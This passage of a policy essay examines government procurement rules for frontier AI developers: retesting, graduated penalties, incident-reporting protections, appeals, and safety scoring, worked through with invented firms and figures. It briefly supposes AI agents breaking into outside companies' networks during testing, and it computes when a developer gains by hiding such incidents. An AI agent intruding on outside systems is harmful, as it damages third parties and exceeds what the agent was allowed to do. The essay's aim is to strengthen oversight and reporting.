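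**Retesting after major changes** prevents a developer from qualifying with one model and selling a very different one. Yearly examinations alone would not catch a dangerous change until the next one. With eight-week evaluations and about nine new versions a year, as in the earlier example, fully testing every version would take about 72 weeks. If only two versions need the full evaluation and the rest get a short automated test, the total falls to 16 weeks plus the short tests.

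The government should decide beforehand which changes need the full evaluation, such as a newly trained model, a weaker safety filter, or a new ability to run code or act on outside systems. Other changes would get a shorter test, though a seemingly minor change can make a model less safe in ways that test misses. A developer should be able to release an urgent security fix immediately and have it tested afterwards.

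### Penalties officials will use

If removal is the only penalty, officials will avoid it whenever agencies rely on the firm. In the earlier example, keeping Birch risked $100 million of harm, but replacing it would have cost $300 million. Stopping new orders from Birch might cost agencies only $10 million, so officials could afford to do it. **Graduated penalties** might start with a formal warning, followed by a halt in new orders, a ban on high-risk uses and finally removal.

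Developers may treat small penalties as an ordinary business expense. A developer that saves $5 million through a lapse still comes out ahead after paying a $1 million penalty. Officials may also keep choosing the mildest penalty to avoid an argument. A published schedule that increases the penalty for each repeated lapse would limit both problems, but it would leave officials less room to consider unusual circumstances.

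A government also needs **at least two usable suppliers for each need**, so that no firm becomes too important to punish. To remove one and still have two, it must start with three. An approved firm is not necessarily usable. An agency that runs its claims system on Birch's model and has never tried Alder's doesn't know how long switching would take. It could find out by sending a small part of its real work to Alder, but it would have to pay for two connections and might lose a volume discount.

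A government could give developers **larger contract shares for higher safety scores**, so that they have a reason to improve beyond the pass mark. Evidence on frontier developers is too crude to justify different shares for scores of 87 and 88. Broad score bands are better, although two similar firms may fall on opposite sides of a boundary. The shares should apply mainly to new orders, because moving existing work between developers whenever a score changed would cost agencies more than the incentive is worth.

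### Reporting an incident and contesting a penalty

Developers need **protection when they report incidents promptly**, or they will hide them. This protection should cover the report but not the conduct behind the incident. If a developer reports a break-in within 72 hours, the government could agree not to remove the developer from the approved list for that incident, while still requiring repairs and a new test. Federal contractors are used to this deadline. Mondaq's *FAR Council Proposes Consolidated Part 40 Framework* (2026) describes 72 hours as the standard reporting time in proposed rules on prohibited suppliers.

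The protection lets a firm that has caused real harm stay on the list, and its victims may reasonably think it was treated too leniently. The protection should not apply to a firm that reports only after learning that a journalist has the story, or to one that keeps having the same accident. Three days is too short to reconstruct what a complicated agent did, so the first report should be brief, with a full one to follow.

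Giving firms **notice, reasons and an appeal** makes it harder for officials to remove a firm for criticising them or refusing a contract term. It also catches honest mistakes. Brundage and colleagues want companies to have a structured chance to correct factual errors in an audit, but not to influence its conclusions.

Because appeals take time and the product may be dangerous, officials could suspend a model immediately, but the suspension would end unless they showed their evidence to a judge within ten days. Ten days may be too short for a complex case, and some evidence will be secret. But a ten-day limit would be much better for the supplier than the 200 days Anthropic waited for a ruling in Washington. An appeal also needs a law that limits the grounds for removal, because a judge may have little to review if officials can remove a firm for any "risk".

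### Four developers, one year

Suppose a government applies all these rules to $60 million of new AI orders each quarter. Alder, Birch and a third frontier developer, Elm, are on the list. Alder is in the higher safety band and gets 40% of the orders, and the others get 30% each. If officials withhold one developer's orders, they give those orders to the highest-rated remaining developer, but no developer may receive more than 60% of the total. Cedar wants to sell a simpler product for low-risk work, which has its own budget. All the amounts are invented.

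In January, Alder passes its annual examination. Cedar fails a shorter one because its chatbot reveals other users' questions. The examiners explain the fault, and Cedar repairs it and passes in April. The government pays $200,000 for each attempt.

In March, one of Birch's agents breaks into an outside company's network during a test. Birch reports it within 72 hours, pays $2 million for a review and loses half its new orders for a quarter. It passes a new test in June. Dogwood, whose chatbot runs on Birch's model, can keep serving its existing customers throughout.

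Elm has a similar break-in that month and hides it. In June, the victim traces the attack to Elm. Elm gets a hearing, loses, and can't take new orders for a year. It must also pay a $10 million penalty written into its contract. Agencies that already use its model have six months to switch.

| New orders | Alder | Birch | Elm | Cedar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January to March | $24 million | $18 million | $18 million | $0 |
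| April to June | $33 million | $9 million | $18 million | $0.5 million |
| July to September | $36 million | $24 million | $0 | $0.75 million |
| October to December | $36 million | $24 million | $0 | $0.75 million |
| **Year** | **$129 million** | **$75 million** | **$36 million** | **$2 million** |
| Year without any incidents | $96 million | $72 million | $72 million | $2 million |

Birch sold slightly more than it would have without any incidents because it picked up some of Elm's orders, but it couldn't have known in March that it would. If it keeps 30% of its sales as profit, it expected reporting to cost $2.7 million in lost profit and $2 million for the review, a total of $4.7 million.

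Hiding the incident would have put $21.6 million of Birch's profit at risk over a year. Without a penalty, a 20% chance of discovery makes the expected loss only $4.3 million, so Birch would have done better to stay silent. The $10 million penalty raises the expected loss to $6.3 million, which makes reporting cheaper. If the chance of discovery fell below about 15%, hiding would be cheaper again. The government therefore has to work at discovering incidents, for example by protecting employees who report them and inspecting developers' records.

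Alder's reward for safety is modest. Without the incidents, the higher band would have brought it $16 million more in orders than an equal share, yielding $4.8 million in profit. That could pay for more testing but not for a long delay to an important release. Alder also gained $33 million in orders from its rivals' incidents, so it has a reason to report them and perhaps to exaggerate them.

Cedar earns $600,000 before the cost of preparing for the examinations, so if preparation cost $250,000, it makes $350,000. A $2 million examination would have kept it out. The government spent $400,000 to admit a firm that sold $2 million that year, which is expensive unless Cedar grows or makes the larger firms compete harder.

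### Minimum safety terms for every seller

A government could instead let anyone sell who accepts the same safety terms, such as allowing tests, meeting a minimum test result and reporting incidents. Cedar could start selling in January and repair its chatbot when a test found the fault. Birch would report its break-in because its contract required it. Agencies could end Elm's contracts when they learned it had broken the reporting rule, but Elm could bid for the next one unless officials also issued an exclusion order.

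US law allows this, though the overhaul removed one convenient tool. Officials could once set "special standards" for a whole class of purchases and apply them to every bidder. Koses says GSA has removed the section that allowed this and that it may return as non-binding guidance. According to the statute on GovInfo, agencies can still include a minimum performance standard when they describe what they want. If bidders must pass a test before the award, the test becomes a qualification requirement, with all the protections described earlier.

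A minimum can be a safety case rather than a fixed score. In a safety case, a company argues, with evidence, that its system is safe enough for a particular use. Madalina Nicolai proposed using safety cases in public procurement in a 2024 course project. They would suit products as different as a library chatbot and a fraud detector, but every agency would need someone able to recognise a bad argument.

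Minimum terms work better than a closed list when officials can state what they want and check whether they got it. They also suit low-risk products, for which a long examination costs more than the harm it could prevent. They work less well when safety depends on effort that no contract can describe, such as how hard engineers look for unfamiliar dangers. A firm that meets every written term has nothing more to gain from that effort.

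### Safety points in open bidding

Awarding points for safety when scoring bids would reward developers for exceeding the minimum. Points work best when several capable firms compete and examiners can measure the differences, as the Italian utility did when it scored its contractors. US agencies generally have to announce the significant factors they will score, so bidders would know that safety counts. But the statute requiring this exempts small purchases and commercial products bought through special simplified procedures, and these exemptions may cover many AI tools.

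Points give a government less power to punish concealment. Suppose Birch sells $72 million a year through open bidding, each safety point is worth 1% of the price, and Birch has 16 points. If it reports an incident and loses six points, it must cut its prices by 6% to win the same work, which would cost it $4.3 million over a year. If it hides the incident, it has a 20% chance of losing all 16 points, which would cost it $11.5 million. The expected loss from hiding is only $2.3 million, so Birch would stay silent. The government would need to add a fine or a temporary ban, as it did for Elm.

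Both open systems could use the same central examination as a closed list. Suppose 50 agencies each examined four developers at $200,000 per developer. They would spend $40 million, while one central examination of each developer at $2 million would cost $8 million. Agencies could use the results to check a minimum or award points without shutting anyone out.

Closing the list adds the threat that a developer could lose all its government business at once. A closed list is most useful when an accident could be catastrophic, safety is hard to specify in a contract, and the government has at least three usable suppliers. With only one or two, the threat isn't believable, and minimum terms enforced by fines would probably work better.

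Open bidding can also become closed in practice. Proposed federal rules would require agencies to turn first to certain government-wide contracts and get senior approval for exceptions, according to the second instalment of Wiley's *FAR Council Issues Second Round Of FAR Overhaul Proposed Rules* (2026). If officials chose such a contract for AI that included only Alder, Birch and Elm, Cedar would be largely shut out, even if no one had questioned its safety.

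A government can set different procurement rules for different uses. Brundage and colleagues recommend audit requirements in public procurement, with particularly strong requirements for areas such as health and defence. A military hospital might have to buy its diagnostic system from an approved developer, while a town library could buy a chatbot from anyone who accepted the minimum terms.
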